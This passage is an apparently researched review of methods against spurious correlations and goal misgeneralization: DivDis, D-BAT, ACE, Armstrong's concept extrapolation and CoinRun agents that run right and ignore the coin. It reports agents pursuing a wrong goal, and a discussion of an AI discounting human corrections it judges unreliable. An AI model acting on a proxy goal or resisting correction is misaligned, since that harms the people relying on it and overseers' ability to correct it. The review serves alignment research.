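DivDis is therefore attractive when nobody has labelled the groups, and Lee and colleagues found that even accuracy on held-out source data worked well for choosing its settings. But 55.0% is a weak result for a two-class task. When someone has identified exceptions in the source data, using them directly can work much better.

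The researchers also tested DivDis on detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Many of the patients had already been treated with a chest drain, a thin tube visible in the X-ray. A model that relies on the drain to detect the condition is useless for patients who still need a diagnosis. The researchers measured how reliably each model ranked an X-ray with the condition above one without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DivDis raised this score slightly for patients without drains, from 0.717 to 0.737, and lowered it slightly for patients with drains, from 0.904 to 0.902. To get this result, the researchers had sampled the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing that drains are the problem.

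### Disagreement as a warning

An ensemble trained to disagree can also indicate when an input is unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks to recognize five kinds of object, then tested them on pictures from a different collection, for which none of the five answers was right. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen answer a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. The D-BAT ensembles were only slightly less accurate on familiar objects, at 91.2% against 92%.

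In a simpler test, pairs of networks learned to distinguish zeros from ones and were then shown blends and exaggerations of the two digits. Ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes. D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about strange images far from the boundary, so their uncertainty was a better sign that the training data didn't cover such cases. However, they had been trained to disagree on other digits, so this result also depended on having suitable unlabelled examples.

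DivDis instead uses disagreement to choose one head. The heads give different predictions for a batch of target pictures, and the system keeps one head after a person answers a few questions. If new kinds of ambiguity appear later, there are no other heads whose disagreement could reveal them. The system could keep the other heads as monitors, but the published procedure ends once one is chosen.

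### What the methods assume

Both methods need the intended rule to be among those that fit the source data well, so neither suits structural conflict like that in the original Colored MNIST. Lee and colleagues state that DivDis won't produce diverse heads when only one rule can reach low training error. Designers also choose the number of heads, and two heads can't represent four competing rules separately.

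Training networks to disagree works only if learning a new feature is an easier way to disagree than using a shortcut. If the target pictures come from a different camera, a large network may learn to recognize the camera and reverse its answers, because that is easier than learning about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a poor choice of unlabelled data can introduce this kind of shortcut. The best values of α in their experiments ranged from 1 down to 0.000001, partly because larger networks learn such shortcuts more easily. Choosing among these values would be hard without labelled target data.

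Above all, both methods need unlabelled target data in which the features do not always occur together. If every target picture showed a cow on grass or a camel on sand, the animal and background rules would give identical answers, and neither penalty could distinguish them. Models could disagree only by making mistakes. The experiments used favourable data, since the spurious feature was statistically independent of the label in the target sets for Waterbirds and for the stacked digits and vehicles.

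Pagliardini and colleagues tried to remove this requirement by altering training examples until two networks disagreed about them. That worked for points on a plane but not for images, because deep networks change their answers in response to tiny alterations unrelated to the features at issue. A designer using either method on the tank photographs would therefore still have to collect pictures of tanks in sunshine or empty forest under cloud before training began, though nobody would have to label them all or even know which pictures they were.

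## Concept extrapolation and the CoinRun test, 2020 to 2023

DivDis and D-BAT train classifiers, but the MIRI researchers had worried mainly about systems that pursue goals. Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied the problem in such systems. In 2020 he began writing about what an AI should do when the concepts that define its goal stop working, and he later co-founded the company Aligned AI to develop the idea.

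Most concepts are bundles of features that usually occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. People once defined it as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and always came with other signs, such as permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Modern medicine can stop a patient's heart without causing the other signs, and the patient may be walking the next day. A police AI that used the old definition would therefore arrest heart-transplant surgeons.

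Armstrong calls this model splintering. The remedy is concept extrapolation, which extends the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

An AI can also cause the splintering itself. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview, Armstrong describes a system that earns reward for images labelled "happy". Every such image shows a smiling person and has the word "happy" written on it, so the face and the text predict the reward equally well. Once the system learns to change the text, it can write "happy" on an image of a frowning person. Armstrong wants the system to notice then that the reward could have been for either feature, and to list both as candidates.

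### A formal version

In Armstrong's toy formalism, a model of the world has three parts. F is a set of features, E is the set of situations the model covers, and Q is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. For an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, and Q expresses the gas law that connects them. A refined model might add the space the molecules take up, which differs between gases. A map q then takes each situation in the refined model to one in the original model by dropping the added feature.

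Now suppose that the old model came with a reward function R, which gives each situation a score. A new reward function R* is an acceptable extension if

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every detailed situation e that corresponds to an old one. R* must therefore agree with R wherever R applied, and it may do anything elsewhere. The reward has splintered when several simple extensions disagree about the new situations.

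For example, suppose that a sorting machine has met only red cubes and blue eggs, and earns a point for each red cube. Any reward of the form

a · (number of red objects) + (1 − a) · (number of cubes)

fits this history, because each red cube counts a + (1 − a) = 1 and each blue egg counts 0. The first blue cube counts 1 − a, which the history doesn't determine.

This definition depends on the word "simple". Without it, a reward that counts every red object except the one that arrives next Tuesday would also be an acceptable extension, and every reward would splinter all the time. Armstrong admits that he has no precise account of which extensions are natural. KWIK learning has the same gap, since someone has to supply a short list of plausible rules.

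One practical lesson of the formalism is that an AI should extend its goal from the original training data each time, and never from its latest interpretation of that data. Suppose that the AI detects only colour when it leaves the training environment. There then seems to be only one way to extend "Count the red objects", even after the AI begins to detect shape. The ambiguity appears only if the AI rechecks the original examples and finds that all the red objects were cubes.

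Armstrong told AXRP that the formalism can express any change in a world model, but that he didn't know whether it was useful except as a thinking tool. He expected to learn more from experiments.

### When to extend, hedge or ask

Some concepts extend to new situations in one obvious way. A car in a new colour is still a car, and physicists had little choice about how to carry the concept of energy over from Newton's mechanics to relativity. Armstrong thinks this is common in physics because the older concepts were approximations to a simple underlying reality. Other concepts split, as the old idea of temperature did into at least two, a quantity in physics and the sensation of feeling hot or cold.

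If several extensions remain, the AI can act conservatively by looking for outcomes that all of them rate fairly well. One of Armstrong's suggestions is to add the logarithms of the candidate rewards. Suppose an agent spends a share s of its effort on one candidate and the rest on another. If it adds the rewards themselves, it will put everything into whichever is easier to produce. The sum log s + log(1 − s) is largest at s = 1/2 and falls without limit as either share approaches zero, so an agent that maximizes it will split its effort equally. This fails when the candidates are opposites, since anything that raises one lowers the other.

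The AI can also ask a person, and a good time to ask is when its reward splinters. Armstrong's plan resembles MIRI's request in this respect, but he regards asking as a "practical stopgap" for systems much less intelligent than people. He thinks the harder task is to get the right extension among the candidates at all. If an AI is hesitating between videos of happy people and actual happy people, most of the problem is already solved.

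### Agents that go right

For its test, Aligned AI chose CoinRun, a simple platform video game with an unlimited supply of computer-generated levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game. The player starts at the far left and has to reach a single coin at the far right without touching obstacles or monsters. Only the coin earns a reward. A level ends when the player gets the coin, dies or has taken 1,000 steps.

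"Get the coin" and "go to the right" are therefore completely correlated. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the hazards skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. They expect goal misgeneralization to be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer toward very bad outcomes. They attribute it to underspecification: the training rewards fit more than one goal, so the goal the agent learns depends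 on which is easiest for the learning algorithm to learn.

Their agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The two had learned different wrong goals. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The actor had just learned to move right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, moving past the positions that the critic rated highest.

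In a maze experiment, an agent showed the same preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found in classifiers. The agent had been trained to find a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

More varied training greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins placed anywhere. A maze task required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Both remedies also require designers to know which features to separate, and to give rewards in levels where those features don't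 coincide.

### The Aligned AI agent

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the goal without any such levels in the rewarded training data. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), belongs to the same family as DivDis, and they believed it was the first of that family to work in reinforcement learning.

1. The agent trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right, and recorded which situations earned a reward. Each record consisted of the last two images from the game and a grey bar that encoded the agent's action.
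2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly to the right, and saved the first 50 steps of each. It received no rewards.
3. ACE compared these records with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. R₀ corresponded to reaching the right end and R₁ to getting the coin.
4. The agent could show a person two images, one that scored highly under each candidate. The person chose the one with the coin.
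5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using its own estimate of R₁ as the reward.

A second version, the "prudent" agent, skipped the question and maximized the average of R₀ and R₁. The researchers compared both with a standard agent and with a baseline that moves or jumps to the right at random and picks up the coin only when it is in the way. They tested the trained agents on 50,000 new levels.

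| Agent | What it received from the new kind of level | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward baseline | nothing | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | nothing | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | unrewarded play | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent | unrewarded play and one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The agents' behaviour supports the view that the goal itself had changed. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right wall forever with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin. In another, the coin lay near some monsters. The standard agent stayed on the left because it would have had to get past them, but the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, which ends the level.

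### One bit and fifty levels

Armstrong and colleagues write that their agent "uses no new reward information in the new environment". However, Kahn (2023) wrote in the magazine *Fortune* that the agent needed 50 examples with the coin in different places before it learned that the goal was to get the coin.

The 50 examples are the levels that the agent explored without reward. They included levels where the coin was not at the right end, which is enough to produce two hypotheses. The agent couldn't tell from them which hypothesis the designers meant, because an unrewarded level is equally compatible with both. A person selected "get the coin" by choosing between two images, which is one bit of information.

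The statement about reward information is accurate for the prudent agent. For the ACE agent, which scored best, it is accurate only if it refers to rewards from the game. That agent also depended on the person's answer, which is information about the reward. The prudent agent's score is almost exactly halfway between those of the standard and ACE agents, so about half of the improvement came without the answer.

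Kahn also describes ACE as testing which hypothesis best accounts for the new data, but in the published experiment a person chose the hypothesis, and Armstrong and colleagues leave automatic selection to later papers. The agent also encountered moved coins beyond the 50 levels, during the final 100,000 steps of training. A level lasts at most 1,000 steps, so those steps amount to at least 100 more plays.

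One bit is still very little information. Langosco and colleagues randomized the coin's position in 2% of their training levels. Doing the same with the 100,000 levels Aligned AI used would mean rewarding an agent in 2,000 levels with a randomly placed coin.

### Whether this solves the problem

The ACE agent missed the coin in 28.3% of the levels, against 40.9% for the standard agent, so it removed a little under a third of the failures. This result is much narrower than the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", and its conclusion that ACE could scale to a full solution. The paper doesn't compare the ACE agent with one that received true rewards for randomly placed coins, so readers can't tell how many of the remaining failures come from an imperfect goal and how many from hard levels.

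The comparison with the standard agent also combines the effects of exploring the new levels, training on them and receiving a human answer, since only the ACE agent had these advantages. The 59% that Kahn calls the previous best is the score of the standard agent that Aligned AI trained for the comparison. Armstrong and colleagues note that this score differs considerably from the figures of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

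With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels shifts an agent's score by only about 0.2 percentage points. The training seed could matter more, as it did in the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, but the paper gives only one score for each agent.

Aligned AI was reporting on its own product, ACE, which it describes as proprietary. (An algorithm for classifiers published in 2025 has the same name.) According to Kahn, the company had a patent pending and had recently raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. The paper gives the algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how it forms the two reward functions, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment from the paper or check how much the method was adapted to a game whose two candidate goals were already known. The scores may still be correct, but they come from one company's test on one game.

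The agent also played 50 levels of the new kind before it asked anything, which is harmless in a game but could do harm elsewhere. Armstrong told Kahn that half as many examples already gave good progress. He said the company was aiming for none, so that a system would work out the right goal the first time it encountered an unfamiliar case. MIRI's standard of no significant mistakes would require something close to this.

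### Objections and replies

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Armstrong on whether any list of extensions could be adequate. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so the world is almost always in a state that no training data cover. For any value, one could imagine an extension that reverses it once the chain reaches a certain length, so that someone who wants a high bank balance today would want a low one tomorrow.

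Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly and that the space of possible extensions is huge. He said he needed only one from the much smaller set that people would find acceptable. He also argued that strange extensions tend to cancel out, because for each one that reverses a value there is another, equally arbitrary, that doubles it. Filan objected that averaging a value with its opposite gives zero, so the AI would stop caring about anything.

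The total depends on the weights. If the ordinary extension of a value X has weight w, and the reversal and the doubling each have weight v, the total is wX − vX + 2vX = (w + v)X, which is still a positive multiple of X. If the list contains only X and −X with equal weights, the total is zero. Someone therefore has to decide which extensions to include and how to weight them. Armstrong compared this to the general problem of induction and appealed to simplicity, to the fact that no known human value behaves this way, and to people's own views about how their values should change. These are sensible grounds for choosing a prior, but he had no procedure for deriving one from them.

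Even an ordinary dataset has more candidate features than people notice. Armstrong's example is a picture of two identical digits, one above the other. People see two features, but a classifier could also use each curve of each digit. He proposes using new unlabelled data to find which features actually vary separately. This makes the list manageable, but only for ambiguities that have already appeared in the data.

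In a forum discussion of Armstrong's original proposal, one reader thought measures of uncertainty would suppress many kinds of failure but warned against expecting them to detect every bad situation in advance. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree and only one part of the process. Partial detection is a reasonable aim for most uses, but it gives up the guarantee that attracted MIRI to KWIK learning.

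Armstrong doesn't believe that human values determine a single extension. People hold fragments of values formed in particular circumstances, and these often conflict. He told AXRP that theory can neither guarantee success nor rule it out, because there is no true essence of human value to reach. His favourite example of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what the words originally meant. But he suggests that the concept of human rights would be much harder to extend if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. Judging whether an extension is good also depends on values, which need extending in turn. Asking a person can settle whether a game is about coins, but the person may not yet have an answer to questions about how to extend values.

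Filan also asked how the idea relates to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Armstrong sees corrigibility itself as an extension of the concept of a well-intentioned assistant. But he thinks most proposals for corrigibility replace an AI's goal with another, whereas concept extrapolation changes the goal in a way that could look, in retrospect, like learning more about a goal the AI had all along. Such an AI has less reason to resist correction, because it treats correction as evidence. But it will discount feedback it considers unreliable, and its view of what is reliable depends on the values it has extrapolated so far. If the right extension was never among the candidates it considers, human objections may not add it. People therefore still need to be able to impose corrections, even if concept extrapolation gives the AI a way to interpret them.

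Another forum reader doubted that the problem would persist in advanced systems, arguing that an AI able to do science would notice that two goals fit its history and would run an experiment or ask. This resembles Christiano's objection to Yudkowsky, and the answer is similar. As Armstrong has argued more recently, knowing that people would prefer the coin doesn't make an agent pursue it. In 2026 he was seeking support for a new research programme whose first stage is to build an AI that recognizes when a situation is outside the range its values were trained for. He evidently doesn't think the CoinRun result settled how to do this.

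### Asking for help during play

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun to test a more direct remedy, an agent that asks for help when it is unsure. A "weak" agent was trained with the coin always at the right, and an "expert" agent with the coin in random places. In the test levels, the weak agent could ask for help at any step, and the expert then chose its action for that step. The weak agent received only these actions and never learned what the goal was.

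The first methods had the weak agent ask for help when it was uncertain about its next move. For example, the researchers measured how high the probability of the agent's most probable action usually was in training, and had the agent ask whenever this probability fell below a threshold during play. With each of five such measures, the agent played better than it did without help, even when it rarely asked.

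But the agent seldom asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level. It made most of its requests too late, at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had failed to end. The agent was also no less confident overall in the new levels, since a threshold that would trigger a request in 20% of training steps triggered one in about 20% of test steps.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD, which learns a tight sphere around familiar examples and flags whatever falls far outside it. It did barely better than the action-based methods when applied to the raw images, but clearly better when applied to the weak agent's internal representation of each image. However, an agent that asked for help at random matched the better version of the detector and significantly outperformed all the methods based on action uncertainty. Random requests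 probably help because many come early, while the expert can still guide the agent to the coin.

To find out how much better asking the expert could work, the researchers trained two controllers, directly on levels with randomly placed coins, to decide at each step whether the weak agent or the expert should act. Both far outperformed every other method. This result helps explain the earlier failures, but the approach isn't a practical remedy because it requires rewards from the environment that was supposed to be new.

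| What the controller could see | Asked when a coin was present | Asked when no coin was present |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Weak agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller given the images asked about coins, while the one given only the internal representation asked near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent doesn't represent the coin at all, which fits the earlier finding that a coin made no difference to the critic's estimates. The agent had no need to track the coin during training because the coin never provided new information.

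An agent like this can't be uncertain about whether the coin matters, so a method that relies on its uncertainty or internal features is unlikely to produce the right question. ACE is less exposed to this problem because it formed its candidate goals from recorded images of the game, where the coin was still visible. DivDis is more exposed because its heads share the layers that determine which features are kept, although training the heads to disagree also trains those layers.

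## How unlabelled data shape the hypotheses found, 2023 to 2025

DivDis and D-BAT use unlabelled target data to make their hypotheses differ, so those data partly determine which rules they find. In the example of cows and camels, the most important factor is how often the animal and the background conflict. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the mix rate, the share of target inputs on which the candidate concepts give different answers. If 10 of 100 target pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the mix rate is 0.1.

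Lee and colleagues ran several of their tests of DivDis on target data with a mix rate of 0.5. Ordinary target data may be much less mixed, since most new photographs of cows, for example, will still show them on grass.

### What a low mix rate does to the penalties

Suppose that the mix rate is 0.1 and that the two classes and the two kinds of conflict are equally common. A head that reads the animal and a head that reads the background then both answer "cow" for 45% of the target pictures and both answer "camel" for another 45%. They split on the remaining 10%. Their mutual information, which DivDis tries to minimize, is

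0.9 · ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 · ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

A head that predicts "cow" whenever the animal faces left could replace the background head. If left-facing animals are equally common among cows and camels, this head is independent of the animal head, so their mutual information is zero. The penalty therefore favours this meaningless pair over the correct pair of animal and background heads.

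The source labels counteract this, because both heads have to classify cows on grass and camels on sand correctly in the source data. If both heads also classified these combinations correctly in the target data, no pair could have lower mutual information than one head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background. But a network that recognizes target pictures by the camera that took them can fit every source label and still sort the target pictures by the direction the animal faces.

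D-BAT penalizes agreement on every target picture, including the 90% on which the animal and background rules rightly agree. If both networks are 99% sure, the penalty per picture is about 3.9 where they agree and 0.02 where they disagree. The table gives the penalty for the correct pair at different mix rates. The lowest possible value is zero for both methods.

| Mix rate | Mutual information (DivDis) | Average agreement penalty (D-BAT, 99% sure) |
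|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 2.95 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Daniels and colleagues prove that each penalty reaches its minimum for the correct pair at only one mix rate. That rate is always 1 for D-BAT. For DivDis, it is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, where p and q are the shares of target pictures that the two concepts label "cow". This equals 0.5 if either concept divides the pictures evenly, but it can be quite different if both divide them unevenly. In one of their tests on celebrity faces, the mix rate was 0.75 and the formula also gives about 0.75, so the DivDis penalty happened to suit the data.

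### Tests with different target data

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already measured this dependence in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They began with points on a plane, where the intended rule classified points by horizontal position and the spurious rule by vertical position. The source points lay in two opposite quadrants, so both rules fitted them perfectly. The first hypothesis was always the spurious rule, and each method then had to find a second hypothesis with a straight boundary. To compare the penalties fairly, they also trained DivDis one hypothesis at a time, as D-BAT does.

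For DivDis, independence means that the second hypothesis disagrees with the first on half the target points. At a mix rate of 0.5, the intended rule meets this condition, and DivDis finds exactly the intended boundary. At a mix rate m above 0.5, the intended rule disagrees with the spurious one on more than half the points, so the second hypothesis has to misclassify a share (m − ½)/m of the conflicting points. That share is a third at a mix rate of 0.75, where the boundary tilts about 34 degrees away from the intended one, and half at a mix rate of 1, where it tilts about 45 degrees.

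D-BAT finds the intended boundary at a mix rate of 1. At a mix rate of 0.5 and with a strong enough penalty, it finds the spurious rule with its answers reversed, which contradicts every source label.

The same pattern appeared when Benoit and colleagues trained small image networks on digits stacked with vehicles or clothing. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points at other rates. Both methods' accuracy approached chance as the mix rate approached zero. Tuning the penalty strength separately for each mix rate didn't change the pattern.

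The effect was much smaller on celebrity faces, where the networks had to identify hair colour and gender was the spurious feature.

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, one hypothesis at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |

D-BAT's average accuracy was 1.8 points lower at the worse of the two nonzero rates than at the better one, and DivDis's was 1.3 points lower. With no conflicting pictures at all, average accuracy fell by about 10 points for D-BAT and 13 for DivDis. On this dataset, then, whether the target data separated the features mattered far more than how often they did. Average accuracy can hide larger changes in the rarest group.

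In all these tests, Benoit and colleagues assumed that the best hypothesis would be chosen, so the figures measure only whether training had produced a good one.

### Why disagreement alone is not enough

Benoit and colleagues also argue that hypotheses can be as diverse as anyone could ask and still all be useless. Take four target pictures whose correct answers are 1, 1, 0, 0. The following seven rules each give one answer per picture:

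0000, 1111, 0101, 1010, 0011, 0110, 1001.

Any two of these rules agree on at most half the pictures, and none gets more than half right. The Hadamard code, from coding theory, extends this to larger sets. For N target pictures, where N is a power of two, it gives 2N − 1 rules (2,047 for 1,024 pictures) that agree with one another on at most half the pictures and are never more accurate than guessing. A sufficiently flexible network could fit the source labels while implementing any of these rules.

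In practice, networks do not find arbitrary rules like these. Benoit and colleagues tested this by training two new networks, with different seeds, on a hypothesis's answers and measuring how often they agreed on other pictures. The two should usually agree if the answers follow a pattern that networks learn easily. On Waterbirds, agreement was 0.55 for random answers, 0.84 for the correct answers, and 0.86 to 0.91 for the hypotheses from DivDis and D-BAT, so those hypotheses did follow easily learned patterns.

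However, these orderly rules were often the wrong ones. Without pretraining, the better DivDis head had a worst-group accuracy of 28.9% on Waterbirds, and D-BAT's second network had 25.3%. Starting from networks pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs raised these scores to 81.3% and 59.1%, although the rules were no more orderly. Pretraining seems to have determined whether the bird was an easy alternative to the background.

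The results also depended on the kind of pretraining. The next table covers five of the ten networks that Benoit and colleagues compared. ViT is a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches. MAE and DINO are methods for pretraining on unlabelled pictures. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracies with complete correlation, and the Office-Home figures are average accuracies in an unfamiliar visual style.

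| Network | Waterbirds: standard / D-BAT / DivDis | Office-Home: standard / D-BAT / DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6 / 15.0 / 25.0 | 10.4 / 9.5 / 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1 / 67.7 / 70.5 | 58.3 / 58.2 / 55.9 |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 33.1 / 57.2 / 22.7 | 75.9 / 79.2 / 70.7 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 / 55.5 / 38.9 | 61.2 / 61.9 / 47.9 |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2 / 47.6 / 11.2 | 55.5 / 61.6 / 10.3 |

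The best network for Waterbirds was the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels, which the original DivDis and D-BAT papers had used. The ViT pretrained with labels was about 20 points better than standard ResNet-50 on Office-Home, but with DivDis on Waterbirds it did worse than standard training. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the pretrained networks but was never the best choice in these tests, so ImageNet accuracy was not a useful guide either.

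On Office-Home, the choice of network affected accuracy much more than disagreement training did. D-BAT's accuracy ranged from 8% to 79% depending on the network, while switching from standard training to D-BAT with the best network added only 3.3 points. D-BAT helped more on Waterbirds, where it added 37.6 points to the accuracy of the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels. Waterbirds is closer to the problem the methods were designed for, because it has two clear features that are completely correlated.

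Training more hypotheses did not compensate for a poor choice of network. Benoit and colleagues took the second-best network for each method and raised the number of hypotheses from two to five. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's best score stayed at 57.1%, because its later networks scored only about 45%. DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five, and it did worse still with 64. DivDis averages its penalty over every pair of heads, and 64 heads form 2,016 pairs. Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging over so many pairs makes the penalty hard to optimize. A different way of combining the pairs might work better.

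They also designed an experiment in which the best network depended on the target data. The task was to sort photographs of ten kinds of object and animal into two groups of five kinds each. They chose two artificial rules for sorting them, one that a simple fully connected network learned easily and one that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, learned easily. The source data contained only photographs on which both rules gave the correct answer.

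Benoit and colleagues then trained D-BAT with two sets of target data. In the first, the intended rule always conflicted with the shortcut that the fully connected network tends to learn, and conflicted half the time with the one that ResNet-18 tends to learn. D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy with the fully connected network and 56.7% with ResNet-18. The second set swapped the two shortcuts, and accuracy was 55.4% with the fully connected network and 77.0% with ResNet-18. Each network did well only when the intended rule always conflicted with its own shortcut (a mix rate of 1).

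A designer therefore can't determine the mix rate from the target data alone, because the rate depends on which spurious rule the network learns, and that rule may be a pattern nobody has noticed.

### ACE: disagreeing only on selected pictures

Benoit and colleagues suggested combining the two penalties according to an estimate of the mix rate, or collecting target data with a suitable mix rate. Daniels and colleagues instead developed a penalty that applies to only some of the target data. Their method, ACE, has the same name as the algorithm behind Aligned AI's CoinRun agent, but this time the paper describes the whole procedure, for yes/no classifiers. Aligned AI partly funded the work, and two of the authors are from the company.

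With two heads, each training step works as follows.

1. Both heads learn from a batch of labelled source pictures in the ordinary way.
2. For each unlabelled target picture, ACE computes the probability of each possible disagreement. If head 1 gives "cow" a probability of 0.7 and head 2 gives it 0.4, the probability of "cow, camel" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and that of "camel, cow" is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.
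3. ACE selects the k pictures with the highest probability of "cow, camel" and the k with the highest probability of "camel, cow".
4. It treats these disagreements as if they were correct labels. On the first group, it trains head 1 to answer "cow" and head 2 to answer "camel", and on the second group it does the reverse.
5. It ignores the other target pictures and makes a new selection in the next batch.

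The loss for the first group is

(1/k) · Σ [−ln p₁(cow) − ln p₂(camel)],

summed over the k selected pictures, and the second group has the same loss with the answers exchanged. The designer sets k by choosing a lower bound on the mix rate. The experiments used batches of 64 target pictures, so a bound of 0.5 selects 16 pictures for each kind of disagreement and a bound of 0.1 selects 3.

Two heads with different starting weights usually make slightly different predictions, and ACE amplifies those differences where they are already greatest. If both heads confidently classify an image of a cow on grass as a cow, the probability that they disagree in either direction is low, so ACE is unlikely to select the image. Neither head then has to misclassify it to satisfy the penalty.

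Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair reaches the lowest possible loss as long as the bound for each kind of disagreement doesn't exceed its true frequency. In the cow and camel example with heads that are 99% sure, a bound of 0.1 gives the correct pair a loss of about 0.04 at every mix rate from 0.1 to 1. But if the bound is 0.5 and the true mix rate is only 0.1, the correct heads agree on four-fifths of the selected pictures. Their loss is then about 7.4, and training will push the heads toward a worse pair.

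A bound that suits the data overall can also be too high for one kind of disagreement. In the Waterbirds target data that Daniels and colleagues used, 40% of the pictures show one kind of conflict and 10% show the other. Splitting a bound of 0.5 equally would require 25% of each, which is more than the data contain of the second kind. For unbalanced datasets like this, they select the most probable disagreements of either kind, without requiring equal numbers. This generally worked better on the unbalanced datasets, while a separate quota for each kind worked better on the balanced ones.

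A drawback of dropping the quotas is that the combined selection can give a perfect score to heads that disagree in only one direction. Suppose the heads have learned the AND and OR rules for cows and grass. Whenever they disagree, the AND head predicts "camel" and the OR head predicts "cow". Separate quotas penalize this pair because it never produces the opposite disagreement.

A low bound doesn't fully solve the problem either, because other pairs of heads may share the lowest loss. With a bound of 0.1 and a true mix rate of 0.5, two heads can satisfy the penalty by disagreeing on only a fifth of the conflicting pictures. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their proof rules out one source of error but doesn't guarantee that training finds the right rules. Standard training meets the same condition, since it places no penalty on the target data.

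The proof also treats the target data as a whole, while training selects from small batches. If each kind of conflict makes up 5% of the data, about 37% of batches of 64 will contain fewer than three pictures of a given kind. In those batches, a bound of 0.1 would force the heads to disagree on at least one picture where they should agree.

During training, the bound rises in equal steps from zero to its final value. The heads therefore start with their clearest disagreements and later extend them to more pictures. Without this gradual increase, a final bound of 0.5 worked much worse on data with low mix rates. With a final bound of 0.1, the gradual increase made only a modest difference.

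Training on definite labels also encourages the heads to place their boundaries where there are few pictures, since a boundary through a dense group would leave many pictures with uncertain labels. This helps if human concepts have natural gaps between them, as cows and camels do. Daniels and colleagues built such gaps into their version of the four-quadrant example by clustering the points tightly in each quadrant, whereas Lee and colleagues had spread them evenly.

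### Results across mix rates

The main experiment covered six datasets with complete correlation: the four clusters, digits stacked with clothing, digits stacked with vehicles, Waterbirds, celebrity faces and pairs of sentences. Daniels and colleagues set the target mix rate to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and trained each method with three seeds. They measured how accurately the two heads learned both concepts, because a method with no information about which one is intended should find both. They used test labels to match each head to a concept.

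- ACE with a bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose.
- ACE with a bound of 0.5 was the best method at mix rates of 0.5 and above, and did poorly below that.
- DivDis did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both became less accurate away from those rates.

ACE with a bound of 0.5 outperformed DivDis and D-BAT even at the mix rates that suited them. It also had the best or nearly the best worst-group accuracy in almost all conditions on the three more realistic datasets. But neither bound worked well everywhere, so a designer who chooses ACE still needs a rough idea of the mix rate.

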